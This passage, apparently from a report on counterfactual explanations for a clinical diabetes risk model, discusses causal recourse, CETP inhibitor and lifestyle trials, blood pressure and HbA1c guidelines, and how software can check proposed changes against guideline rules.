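Karimi and colleagues' method still aims to change the model's prediction. König and colleagues call a changed prediction "acceptance" and a changed reality "improvement", and they argue that advice should aim at improvement. The distinction matters more for a patient than for a borrower, because a borrower who games the score at least gets the loan, while a patient gets only a low-risk label. A clinic that follows up everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would then stop following her.

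Their method adds the real outcome Y to the causal model as a variable of its own and solves

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y = 1 \mid do(a), x) \geq \bar\gamma$$

where Y = 1 is the good outcome and $\bar\gamma$ is the confidence the user asks for. For the example patient, Y = 1 would mean five years without diabetes, and a 20% risk threshold corresponds to a $\bar\gamma$ of 0.8. Because every action has a cost, the search never suggests acting on something that does not cause the outcome.

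König and colleagues tested this on four simulated or partly simulated data sets, for which they knew the true causal model. In three of them, a person could shift the score without changing the outcome, and there the advice from ordinary counterfactual explanations and from Karimi's method almost never improved the outcome. In one of the three, the model predicted programming skill from factors such as degrees and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The advice from both older methods was only to polish the GitHub profile, while the advice from König's method was to get a degree or more experience, which takes more effort. The older methods' advice also tended to fail when the researchers refitted the model on the same data, and refitting is common for models in use.

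One of their proofs applies to the weight-loss calculation. It shows that the original model stays accurate on average after an action if the action works on true causes of the outcome and no hidden factor influences both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose that high blood pressure is only a marker of diabetes risk and excess weight is a cause. When the patient loses weight, her blood pressure also falls, in line with the difference between heavier and lighter people in the data, so her new score is still a fair guide. If a drug lowers only her blood pressure, her pressure no longer matches her weight as it does in the data, and the score understates her risk. The condition about hidden factors is hard to meet, though, since family history and diet probably affect both weight and diabetes.

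### Raising HDL on its own

One of the patient's five original counterfactuals raised her HDL from 40 to 58 mg/dL and left everything else unchanged. Drug companies have tested a very similar change, though mainly against heart disease rather than diabetes. In observational studies, people with higher HDL have fewer heart attacks, so the companies developed drugs that block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Blocking it raises HDL, and most of the drugs also lower LDL, the cholesterol that statins reduce.

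| Drug | Patients | HDL | LDL | Rate of major cardiovascular events relative to comparison group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | almost unchanged | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% against placebo | non-HDL cholesterol −18% against placebo | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

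Torcetrapib also raised deaths from any cause by 58%, and its maker ended the trial early. The review *Obicetrapib* attributes the harm to effects unrelated to CETP, including higher blood pressure and more aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt. Karimi and colleagues mention "fat-hand" interventions, which change several variables at once. Most drugs do this, so a counterfactual that changes only one biomarker rarely describes what any drug would do.

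Dalcetrapib came closest to changing HDL alone. Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of dalcetrapib in patients with a recent acute coronary syndrome*, enrolled patients whose mean HDL was 42, almost the same as the example patient's. The drug raised HDL by about a third and barely changed LDL. After a median of 31 months, 8.3% of patients on the drug had had a major event, compared with 8.0% on placebo.

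In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues (2017) found that evacetrapib more than doubled HDL, but event rates were 12.9% with the drug and 12.8% without it.

Of the CETP drugs with outcome trial results, only anacetrapib helped. Bowman, Hopewell and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease*, recorded events in 10.8% of patients on the drug and 11.8% on placebo over about four years. NewAmsterdam Pharma's *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) attributes the protection that comes with low CETP activity to lower LDL, not higher HDL. The company has an interest in this explanation because it is developing a CETP drug that lowers LDL, but the dalcetrapib result also supports it. The evacetrapib result fits less well, since that drug lowered LDL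 but did not help, perhaps because patients took it for only about two years. The outcome trial of the company's own drug has no results yet. Interim results are expected in early 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*.

CETP inhibitors look better for diabetes, the outcome the example patient's model predicts. Dangas, Navar and Kastelein (2022), in *The effect of CETP inhibitors on new-onset diabetes*, describe the reduction in new cases as an established side benefit of these drugs. *Hyperlipidaemia in diabetes* cites two pooled analyses that put the reduction at 12% and 16%, which would lower a 30% risk to about 26% or 25%. Evacetrapib would raise the patient's HDL from 40 to 93 mg/dL, and entering that change into her model gives a risk of 8%. The model's coefficients are invented, so the size of the gap between its prediction and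 the estimates from the pooled analyses means little, but a clinic could run the same check on a real model.

Doctors have also prescribed niacin, a vitamin, to raise HDL. According to the design paper for the anacetrapib trial, *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, niacin raises HDL by 14% to 20%. Adding it to a statin had no effect on cardiovascular events and caused serious adverse events, some of them related to diabetes. Niacin and the CETP drugs both raise HDL but appear to affect diabetes in opposite ways, so the change in a patient's risk depends on what raises her HDL.

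### When the data already contain treatment

A predictor can also point in the wrong direction because doctors have acted on it. A well-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and reanalyse one of its data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. A program that learned simple rules associated asthma with a lower risk of dying.

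Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made these patients appear low-risk.

A counterfactual search on such a model could list "has asthma" among the changes that lower a patient's risk. Preventing the search from changing the diagnosis would stop that suggestion, but the score would still be wrong for everyone with asthma, and so would every counterfactual that started from it.

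The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they scored 0.86 on AUC, a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. Both kinds of model had learned the asthma pattern, but in logistic regression the team could see the weight responsible and change it, and they could not tell what else the networks had learned. In Caruana and colleagues' newer model, which adds up one readable curve per input, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause.

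Repairing such a curve requires a doctor who already knows roughly what it should look like, because the records contain few untreated asthmatics to learn from. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana adds that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know what will happen under usual care, and that it needs repair only if it will be used to guide treatment.

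The example patient's model could have a milder form of this problem. Some people have a systolic pressure of 121 without treatment, while others need two drugs to reach it, often because a doctor thought they were at risk. The formula has no input for medication, so it gives both groups the same score. Models trained on fitness tracker data have a related weakness because the wearers chose how much to walk.

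### Trials of the action itself

A randomised trial is as close as medicine can get to Pearl's "do" operator. Patients are assigned to the action at random, so hidden factors such as family history tend to be evenly spread between the groups, even if researchers haven't identified them.

The Diabetes Prevention Program was an American trial with 3,234 participants at high risk of diabetes. *The cost-effectiveness of diabetes prevention* gives their mean age as 51 and their mean BMI as 34, and 68% were women. One group took a lifestyle course that aimed for at least 7% weight loss and at least 150 minutes a week of moderate activity such as brisk walking. Case managers taught the 16 lessons one to one over the first 24 weeks. Sessions after that were mostly monthly. A second group took metformin, 850 mg twice a day, and a third took a placebo.

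*Meal Replacements for Weight-Related Complications in Type 2 Diabetes* reports that after an average of 2.8 years, the lifestyle group had 58% fewer new cases of diabetes than the placebo group, and the metformin group had 31% fewer. Ten years after the start, the reductions were 34% and 18%.

Other trials found effects in the same direction. In the Finnish Diabetes Prevention Study, which *Antihypertensive therapy, new-onset diabetes, and cardiovascular disease* summarises, 522 obese adults received either individual counselling on weight and activity or a control treatment. After about three years, 11% of the counselled group had diabetes, compared with 23% of the control group.

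*Obesity in Prediabetic Patients* reports that in the Da Qing study, which followed 577 people for six years, diabetes developed in 67.7% of the control group, 43.8% of those assigned to diet, 41.1% of those assigned to exercise and 46.0% of those assigned to both. An additive formula would have predicted a lower rate for diet and exercise together than for either alone.

These results offer a rough check on the patient's 20%, which came from the same 7% weight loss. A 58% reduction would lower her risk from 30% to about 13%, and the ten-year reduction of 34% would lower it to 20%. Neither figure matches her five-year horizon, and the trial chose its participants by glucose tests that she has not had. The 20% calculated from her invented equations is at least not too optimistic. Metformin's 31% reduction would lower her risk to about 21%. The model would still label her high risk, even though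 the drug had removed almost a third of that risk.

The trial does not show how much of the benefit came through weight, blood pressure or blood sugar. This matters little for advice, because the course is something a patient can do.

### Without a full causal graph

The main objection to causal recourse is that it requires knowledge that hardly anyone has. König and colleagues accept that causal graphs are rarely available in practice and that the absence of hidden common causes is difficult to test. According to *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), without knowing the true causal equations, nobody can guarantee that an action will change a prediction. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses that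 uncertainty.

Some arrows in the example patient's causal graph are doubtful. Low HDL might contribute to diabetes, or both might result from the body's poor response to insulin. Treating low HDL to prevent diabetes makes sense only in the first case, but the clinic's records could look the same in both.

A researcher who knows the causal graph but not the equations can still estimate an action's average effect among people who match the patient on everything the action does not affect. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) describes this version of König's method as less accurate, because it relies on averages.

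Lenatti's thesis builds a causal graph for type 2 diabetes from primary care records. An algorithm proposes the arrows, given a list of arrows it must include and a list of arrows it may not. Records that span several years help because a cause has to come before its effect. Lenatti then estimates how much a hypothetical intervention would reduce new diabetes cases, and reports the smallest reduction compatible with the analysis, broken down by sex, age, BMI and fasting glucose.

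In Lenatti's simulation of exercise, no plan was enough to prevent diabetes in some of the people who were heading for it. Whether a plan could work depended on how well their bodies responded to insulin and how many insulin-producing cells they had. A graph of routine measurements can miss both. Neither is an input to the example patient's model, so two women with her exact measurements could get very different results from the same walks.

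The other reply is to do without the graph and advise only actions that have reduced the illness itself in trials. The model then identifies who is at high risk, and the trials supply the effect of each action, so the clinic doesn't need to find the smallest change in a patient's inputs. This approach rules out actions that would work but that nobody has tested, and it gives each patient the average result of people who may differ from her. For a 62-year-old with sore knees, a trial of people with a mean age of 51 who aimed for 150 minutes of activity a week is imperfect evidence. But it is evidence about diabetes, whereas the 19.9% listed for an HDL of 58 is only the formula's output. A clinic that followed this rule would drop the HDL change from her five original counterfactuals and keep weight loss, through a course like the trial's, with metformin as the alternative.

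## When a feasible change is medically sensible

Based on the trials, weight loss is the best-supported way for the example patient to lower her risk of diabetes. The trials do not establish how much weight she should lose, or what her doctor should do about her systolic pressure of 148, which endangers her heart regardless of its effect on her blood sugar. Guidelines give the general rule for whether a feasible change is clinically appropriate, and the clinician judges whether it fits this patient.

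### What a recommendation contains

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a committee writes after reviewing the research on an illness. Two American guidelines are relevant to this patient. The American Diabetes Association (ADA) revises its Standards of Care every year and published the current edition, for 2026, in December 2025. Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues (2025) wrote the current blood pressure guideline, the *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure*, for the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and eleven other professional bodies.

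A full recommendation has five parts, which are often pages apart. The table takes the blood pressure committee's main recommendation on treatment targets and turns each part into a test for a change that a counterfactual search proposes.

| Part | In the blood pressure guideline | Test on a proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Adults with confirmed hypertension and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 7.5% | Does the patient belong to this group? |
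| Target | Systolic pressure below 130 mmHg, with encouragement to get below 120 | Does the change end inside the target? |
| Action | Diet, weight loss, exercise, and drugs from four first-line classes | Can one of these actions bring the change about? |
| Strength | Class 1, level A | How much should a failed test count? |
| Exceptions | Side effects, poor tolerance of the drugs, limited life expectancy | Does anything about the patient call for a milder target? |

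Her doctor can't answer even the first question from the diabetes model's inputs. The 7.5% threshold comes from PREVENT, a calculator that estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and it needs her kidney function, which means a blood test. If her risk is 7.5% or more, the target is a class 1 recommendation, the strongest kind. If her risk is lower, the target is the same but the recommendation is only class 2b, and Jones and colleagues write only that it "may be reasonable".

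Applying a target to the wrong group can make a patient look healthier than she is. *Pharmacologic Approaches to Glycemic Treatment*, a summary from Montana's health department, gives the ADA's goal for most adults with diabetes as an HbA1c below 7%. Doctors diagnose diabetes from an HbA1c of 6.5%. A program that compared the patient's 6.3% with the goal would find nothing to do, even though 6.3% is a warning sign in someone without diabetes.

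Many targets also set an upper limit but no lower one. In the lung-disease study, Lenatti's group discarded a counterfactual that lowered a man's systolic pressure to 97, which meets a target of below 130. A target with a lower limit would rule it out, and the 2024 European guideline has one. *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline-at-a-Glance*, in which Gulati, Moore and Cibotti-Sun compare the two guidelines, gives the European target as 120 to 129 for most adults, provided they tolerate the treatment well.

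A counterfactual explanation does not specify an action. Jones and colleagues recommend drugs for every adult whose average pressure is 140/90 or higher, alongside changes in diet, weight and exercise. For adults between 130 and 139 whose cardiovascular risk is low, they recommend first trying those changes without drugs for three to six months. If repeat readings confirm this patient's pressure of 148, the recommendation is to start drugs along with the other changes.

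Each guideline recommendation has two grades. The class runs from 1 through 2a and 2b to 3, which marks treatments that do not help or that do harm, and the level rates the evidence from A to C. A clinic can use the class to decide what its program does when a suggested change fails a test. ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, are class 3 for women planning a pregnancy because they harm the fetus, so the program should block that suggestion. If a suggestion misses a class 2b target, the program should at most add a comment for the doctor.

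Summaries of guidelines can easily lose the strength of a recommendation. The American Diabetes Association's *Hypertension 2026 ADA Guidelines* (2025) says a systolic goal below 120 "should be encouraged" for people with diabetes at high cardiovascular or kidney risk. Diabetes on the Net, a site for health professionals, summarises the same edition as saying the target "is now recommended". A clinic that based its rules on the summary would apply the target more firmly than the ADA does.

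### Going too far and stopping too short

The strongest warning against changing a risk factor too far comes from ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes), a trial in the United States and Canada that reported in 2008. Among people with type 2 diabetes, those with a higher HbA1c have more heart attacks and strokes. A model trained on their records would therefore predict a lower risk for anyone who lowered their HbA1c, and a counterfactual search would propose lowering it.

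ACCORD tested the change itself by randomly assigning 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes to aim for an HbA1c either below 6.0%, close to that of a person without diabetes, or from 7.0% to 7.9%. Participants had a median HbA1c of 8.1% and either cardiovascular disease or several risk factors for it. Their mean age was 62, the same as the example patient's age. Doctors could combine drugs, including insulin, as they saw fit.

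| | Intensive treatment | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,128 | 5,123 |
| HbA1c goal | below 6.0% | 7.0% to 7.9% |
| Median HbA1c reached | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Patients with a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 |
| Deaths from any cause | 257 (5.0%) | 203 (4.0%) |
| Low blood sugar needing medical help | 10.5% | 3.5% |

The investigators ended the intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years, because there had been one extra death for about every 95 people who aimed for the lower target. The small difference in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths could easily be due to chance.

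Researchers still disagree about the cause. The review *Progress in research on the association between glucose metabolism disorders and intracranial and extracranial atherosclerotic stenosis* cites low blood sugar as an important possible cause. However, a later analysis of ACCORD found that the extra deaths occurred mainly among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7%. The danger may therefore have come more from intensive drug treatment in people who responded poorly than from low HbA1c itself.

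An HbA1c value alone is a poor guide to safety. The example patient's closest counterfactual sets her HbA1c at 5.94%, below the ACCORD goal. That would be little cause for concern if she reached it by changing her diet, but reaching it with insulin and three other drugs would be much riskier. For this reason, the ADA's current goals vary by patient. The goal is below 6.5% only for people with little risk of low blood sugar, such as those with a recent diagnosis and no other illness, and it relaxes to below 8% for older people with several illnesses.

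A counterfactual search is more prone to stopping too short, because it looks for the smallest change and halts at the decision threshold. The clinic chose that threshold to sort patients for follow-up, and it has no particular connection with good health. Raising it from 20% to 25% changed the example patient's required systolic pressure from 121, which is within the guideline target, to 135, which is not, although her arteries were the same. The clinicians in the 2022 survey who objected to a small BMI reduction had the same complaint.

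### Other illnesses, other drugs and missing treatments

The patient's sore knees affect her treatment, even though they are not an input to her risk model. Many people with sore knees take ibuprofen, which Jones and colleagues list among the drugs that weaken any blood pressure treatment because it makes the body hold on to sodium. Combined with an ACE inhibitor, it can also injure the kidneys. If she also switched to a potassium-based salt substitute, which Jones and colleagues suggest for lowering blood pressure, the ACE inhibitor would make it harder for her body to clear the extra potassium, so her doctor would have to monitor her potassium level.

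The choice of drug matters for diabetes as well. Thiazide diuretics, another first-line class, tend to raise blood sugar a little, while ACE inhibitors slightly lower the rate of new diabetes. The risk model has a single input for systolic pressure, so a reading of 121 lowers her predicted risk by the same amount whichever drug she takes.

A search can change only the model's inputs, so it may miss the best treatment. The ADA recommends two newer drug classes, GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors, for many people with type 2 diabetes and heart or kidney disease, in some cases regardless of their HbA1c. Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care* describes a shift over several years towards preventing heart and kidney complications. Suppose a man with diabetes and heart failure has already reached his HbA1c goal. A model whose only diabetes input is HbA1c would predict almost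 no benefit from an SGLT2 inhibitor, even though the drug lowers his risk of a hospital stay for heart failure.

The example patient may be missing a treatment too. GLP-1 drugs also cause weight loss, and Jones and colleagues consider them a possible addition to blood pressure treatment for people with obesity. AJMC (2025), a managed-care news service, cites a pooled analysis in which the drugs lowered systolic pressure by about 5 mmHg in adults without diabetes, largely through weight loss. GLP-1 treatment is not one of her four inputs, so a search over those inputs could not suggest it.

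Many guideline filters would not fix this, because they only remove bad changes and cannot add a treatment that was never on the list. The doctor also has to start from the guideline and check whether the patient is already getting what it recommends for someone like her.

### One search for two diseases

Most risk models predict a single disease, so a patient at risk of two gets two sets of proposed changes, which may conflict. *IMPACT* (Mohanty et al., 2025) presents a system that looks for one set of changes to suit both diseases. The abstract mentions heart attacks and diabetes, but the data cover stroke (5,110 records) and diabetes (768 records). The two models share three inputs: age, average glucose and BMI.

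The system uses a genetic algorithm, NSGA-II. It starts with several hundred random candidates, each a complete set of input values for both models, and calculates both predicted risks for each. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on both risks and better on one. The algorithm favours candidates that no other beats, and among equals it favours those that differ most from the rest. It then recombines the favoured candidates, alters them randomly, and repeats for 20 or 40 rounds.

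The result approximates a Pareto front, the set of candidates for which neither risk can fall without the other rising. Mohanty et al. add a penalty for lowering one risk while raising the other. A user can lock inputs or limit their range, and a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Pro handles the conversation.

They demonstrate it on a 32-year-old unmarried man in private employment. His predicted risk of stroke fell to about 9 in a million and his risk of diabetes to about 1 in 10,000. The values behind these predictions are hard to take seriously:

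- All six sets of recommended values that they print include hypertension, heart disease and smoking. The man had locked his age, sex, marital status and type of work, but not these three, so the search could have changed them and did not.
- The recommended insulin level is between 670 and 693, far above normal and typically a sign that the body is responding poorly to insulin.
- The family-history score, which nobody can change, varies from one recommendation to the next.
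- The permitted range for BMI runs from 10.3 to 29.9, and few people could survive at the bottom of it.

The diabetes records also appear to be the data on women of Pima heritage that Wachter and colleagues used, so a prediction for a man based on them is little better than a guess. The penalty depends only on the two predicted risks, so a smoker with heart disease for whom both models predict low risk incurs almost no penalty. Mohanty et al. argue that the penalty keeps the recommendations "clinically meaningful", but they don't report checking the values with a clinician or against a guideline.

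They are right that separate searches can recommend changing a shared input in opposite directions. For the example patient, though, the target values agree, since lower weight and lower blood pressure help against both diabetes and stroke. Her conflicts come from the treatments. For example, ibuprofen can weaken blood pressure drugs, and a thiazide can raise blood sugar. A search over biomarkers cannot find these conflicts, however many disease models it combines.

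Guideline committees write exceptions for some cases where a feasible change is not medically sensible. For example, the advice on potassium salt makes an exception for people with chronic kidney disease. These exceptions mostly deal with one other illness or drug at a time, so a doctor whose patient has four illnesses still has to work out what the exceptions don't cover.

### The patient's five changes

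| Change | Relevant recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HDL from 40 to 58 mg/dL | No drug recommended simply to raise HDL | Fails, for want of an action |
| Systolic pressure from 148 to 121 mmHg | Below 130, ideally below 120 | Meets the target, but her fall needs attention first |
| Weight from 90 kg to about 71 kg | Loss of at least 5% | Four times the minimum |
| HbA1c from 6.3% to 5.94% | No HbA1c target for people without diabetes | Undecided until someone names an action |
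| Weight to 84 kg, HbA1c to 6.15%, systolic pressure to 138 mmHg | Weight loss of 5% to 7%; systolic pressure below 130 | Right on weight, short on blood pressure |

A loss of 18.5 kg would be a fifth of her weight. Jones and colleagues recommend losing at least 5%, which is 4.5 kg for her. *ADA Publishes 2026 Standards of Care With Updates to Sections on Technology* (Halsey, 2025) gives the ADA's figure for people at high risk of diabetes as 5% to 7%. The American rule of "at least 5%" has no upper limit, so the larger loss does not break it. The European guideline recommends a BMI of 20 to 25. She would have to lose about 22 kg to reach that range, so 18.5 kg is not enough.

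In the main trial of the injected drug tirzepatide in people with obesity but without diabetes, those on a full dose lost about a fifth of their body weight on average after 72 weeks. So the change may now be feasible, but advising it would in practice mean advising a drug, with costs and side effects. Some of the lost weight would also be muscle, which a woman who has already fallen needs. In its announcement of the 2026 Standards, the American Diabetes Association stressed adequate nutrition and physical activity during obesity treatment. Her doctor would probably start with a loss of 5% to 7% and see how she did.

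The 5 kg that the patient and her doctor thought she could lose in a year is 5.6% of her weight. Losing that much would satisfy both American guidelines, but the model would still label her high risk, at 22%.

If she had longer than a year and achieved the whole combined change, her predicted risk would be 18.9% and the model would label her low risk with a systolic pressure of 138, which Jones and colleagues would still class as hypertension. Their target is below 130, and they would have recommended drugs at the outset because she started above 140. Lowering her pressure to 129, with the other two changes as before, would reduce her predicted risk to about 16%, but the reason to treat her blood pressure is to protect her heart and brain, whatever the effect on the prediction.

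A pressure of 121 lies within both the American and the European targets, but her fall is a concern. In the trials that Jones and colleagues reviewed, patients who aimed for less than 130 had more fainting, injurious falls, low blood pressure, kidney injury and sodium or potassium disturbances. These harms were rare. There was one extra case of low blood pressure for every 508 people treated, and one extra sodium or potassium disturbance for every 3,222.

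But those are averages. If treatment multiplies everyone's risk of falling by the same factor, it adds three times as much risk for a woman whose risk is already three times the usual, so one extra fall per 1,500 people treated would become one per 500 among women like her. Her doctor should find out how she fell and measure her blood pressure standing up, since some people fall because their pressure drops when they stand. Her age does not qualify her for a milder target, because the ADA's guidance for older adults starts at 65 and its blood pressure goals are for people with diabetes. A goal of 121 may be reasonable if she tripped on a rug and her standing pressure is normal, but even 129 may be too low if she fainted.

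No guideline sets a target for the HbA1c change, so whether it is sensible depends on how she would achieve it. The Diabetes Prevention Program's lifestyle course suits her age better than metformin does. Among participants aged 60 or over, the course cut new cases of diabetes by 71%, while metformin cut them by 11%, a reduction that may have been due to chance. The trial's overall figure of 31% for metformin is therefore too high an estimate for a woman of 62.

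### Objections to guidelines as the standard

That subgroup result is a small example of the general complaint that guidelines describe average patients. Jones and colleagues largely accept this complaint, writing that a guideline meets patients' needs "in most, but not all, circumstances" and should not replace clinical judgment. They also allow a milder blood pressure target for people with "other clinical features" that warrant one. Nobody can turn "other clinical features" into a test, because the phrase leaves the decision to the doctor.

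A treatment's average effect in trials is better evidence for advice than the risk model's coefficients, which are also averages but don't come from experiments.

Trials often exclude the patients who are hardest to treat. SPRINT, the American trial that did most to establish systolic targets below 120, excluded people with diabetes or a previous stroke and nursing home residents. ACCORD excluded people with recent severe episodes of low blood sugar. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that trials have examined the harms of intensive treatment less carefully than its benefits, and that applying the results in ordinary practice is "challenging".

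Later research can fill some of these gaps. The BPROAD trial enrolled nearly 13,000 people with type 2 diabetes and found fewer cardiovascular events with the lower blood pressure target. Evidence is still limited for frail people with several illnesses. If a proposed change meets a guideline's criteria for such a patient, the clinic has learned only that the change suits healthier people, and the doctor should see this caveat next to the result.

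Blood pressure guidelines also differ on how to define hypertension, when to start treatment and how far to lower blood pressure (Lauder, 2025). In 2017, the American societies lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80, and this change alone raised the share of American adults with hypertension from 32% to 46%.

Guidelines disagree more sharply over HbA1c. In 2018 the American College of Physicians advised a goal between 7% and 8% for most people with type 2 diabetes. The ADA replied that it was "deeply concerned" and defended a goal below 7%, according to PcMED Project's *Hemoglobin A1c Targets for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*. Both bodies relied on largely the same trials, including ACCORD. For frail older people, *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* lists a goal below 8% from the American Geriatrics Society, 8% to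 9% from the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, and 7.1% to 8.5% from Canada.

A clinic can choose one guideline and tell its patients which, but that doesn't settle which guideline is medically right. Where expert bodies read the same evidence and set different targets, the benefits and harms are probably closely balanced, so the patient's own preferences should count for more. The example patient's case is easier because the American and European committees both recommend drugs at her blood pressure, and both recommend losing weight.

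The most practical objection is that guidelines go out of date. The 2025 blood pressure guideline replaced one from 2017, and its committee considered studies published up to January 2025. An adult at low cardiovascular risk whose systolic pressure stayed at 138 mmHg after months of dieting would receive drugs under the 2025 rules but not under the 2017 ones.

The ADA's yearly revision reduces the problem, and the American heart societies now plan to update individual parts of their guidelines as new evidence arrives. But a clinic still has to update the rules it has copied into its software, so it needs to record the guideline edition and date behind each rule and make someone responsible for replacing it.

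Most replies to these objections propose letting the doctor and patient depart openly from the guideline. Jones and colleagues call for shared decision-making, in which the two weigh the options together based on what the patient values. Suppose the example patient is more afraid of another fall than of a stroke, and refuses a second blood pressure drug. She and her doctor might settle on a target below 140 for now. The Indian Health Service's *Diabetes Standards of Care and Resources for Clinicians and Educators* already allows doctors to consider a higher target for some people with diabetes, and the ADA accepts a target below 140/90 for some older adults.

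Her doctor should then record which recommendation they departed from, why, and what would make them reconsider, such as six months without a fall. Without the reason, the next doctor to see a pressure of 138 may take it for an oversight and add the drug she refused. Exceptions can also become an excuse for weak treatment, especially in a busy clinic where raising a target takes less time than helping a patient reach it. If the records show that a clinic has granted exceptions to half its patients over 60, either its doctors are giving up too early or the target does not suit their patients, and someone can read the reasons to find out which.

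## Checking a proposed change against a guideline by computer

A doctor can check five proposed changes against two guidelines by hand, but a clinic that runs its risk model on every patient over 40 would need software to do most of the checking. A guideline filter is any step that removes or alters proposed changes if they conflict with clinical guidelines. It can run during or after the search for changes. It can also give a large language model (LLM) a list of permitted options from which to make the final choice.

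### Where the filter sits

Ustun and colleagues' search covers only the changes open to a given person, and a guideline rule can narrow that set further. For a patient with hypertension, the set would then contain only changes that end with a systolic pressure below 130 mmHg. The search never proposes a change the rule forbids, and if it finds no solution, that proves that no change open to the patient and allowed by the rule would produce the desired prediction.

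*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) describes a method of this kind. The method enforces links between inputs while generating counterfactuals, but the paper's case study is in email marketing. Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, map many points along a model's decision boundary and choose the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. Their counterfactuals were 5% to 50% closer to the original than those of rival methods, but this doesn't help if a doctor thinks the smallest change is too small.

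To build a rule into the search, someone has to write it as a condition on the model's inputs. The example patient's model leaves out falls, kidney function and ibuprofen, so these can affect the search only through limits that a person sets before it starts.

Filtering after the search is easier to add, because it works with any search program and the rules can use the whole medical record. But it can keep only what the search happened to propose. Suppose the clinic requires a systolic pressure below 130, and the patient's doctor sets a floor of 125 until she has looked into the fall. All five of the original changes fail. Four leave the pressure at 148 or 138, and the fifth takes it to 121. Yet a pressure of 129 with a 7% weight loss would satisfy both rules and bring the predicted risk to 19.5%. (This sets aside the limits on what the patient could reach in a year.)

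The filter can also repair a change instead of rejecting it. Reducing the 18.5 kg weight loss to 7% of her weight gives a goal her doctor would endorse, but raises her predicted risk back up to 26%. The program therefore has to run the risk model again after every repair.

In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) used loan data to measure how often searches propose a change that breaks the rules, which they call a loophole, or fail to find a permitted change when one exists, which they call a blindspot. To find the right answer for each person, they listed every combination of inputs the person could reach and ran the model on all of them.

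On one home-loan data set, DiCE proposed a forbidden change for 42.1% of the applicants whom a model had rejected. It found no change for another 42.7%, though about half of those had a permitted one. The forbidden changes broke rules that link several inputs, because DiCE can lock or limit inputs only one at a time. Most guideline rules link several inputs, since the right target for one measurement depends on the patient's other illnesses. Filtering the results after the search would catch the forbidden changes but would not find the permitted ones that DiCE missed. Listing every reachable combination of inputs works only when each input has a limited number of values, so a clinic would have to round blood pressure into bands.

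In the third arrangement, fixed rules produce the list of permitted options, and an LLM picks one after reading the notes, which might mention that the patient hates needles. The LLM cannot recommend a forbidden option as long as ordinary code checks its answer against the list. The clinic still has to write the rules, and it also has to pay for the LLM and check its choices.

### When nothing passes

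The example patient's systolic pressure could fall no lower than 140 within a year, but the guideline rule requires less than 130, so no change satisfies both limits. A search that includes both limits can prove this immediately, whereas DiCE returns an error message suggesting different settings. Kothari and colleagues point out that the user then can't tell whether no such change exists, the search missed one, or the software has a bug.

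When the restrictions conflict, the program should return no plan and refer the patient to a clinician with a list of the conflicting restrictions, rather than relax a limit until it finds a plan. If the limit of 140 assumed no drugs, her doctor can resolve the conflict by prescribing one. The program also needs different messages for "no permitted change exists" and "the search found none", because the second may only mean that a better search is needed. Neither message means that treatment is pointless, since losing 5 kg would still help this patient.

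### One recommendation as a rule

The rule below covers the main blood pressure target from Jones and colleagues' 2025 American guideline. It is an illustration, and a clinic would need its own doctors to write and test any rule it used.

```
RULE     systolic target for adults with hypertension
EDITION  American guideline, 2025 (record who entered it, and when)

1  if repeat readings have not confirmed hypertension:
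       the rule does not apply
2  if average systolic pressure or ten-year cardiovascular risk is missing:
       REFER: obtain it first
3  if life expectancy is limited, or pressure drugs have caused side effects:
       REFER: clinician sets the target
4  if the patient has fallen or fainted, and standing pressure is missing:
       REFER: measure it first                  (clinic's addition)
5  if the proposed systolic pressure is below 120:
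       REFER: agree a lower limit               (clinic's addition)
6  if the proposed systolic pressure is 130 or above:
       if ten-year risk is 7.5% or more: REJECT            (class 1)
       otherwise: add a comment and continue               (class 2b)
7  if average systolic pressure is 140 or above and the change has no drug:
       REPAIR: add "choose a first-line drug"
       (no ACE inhibitor if the patient is planning a pregnancy)
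8  PASS
```

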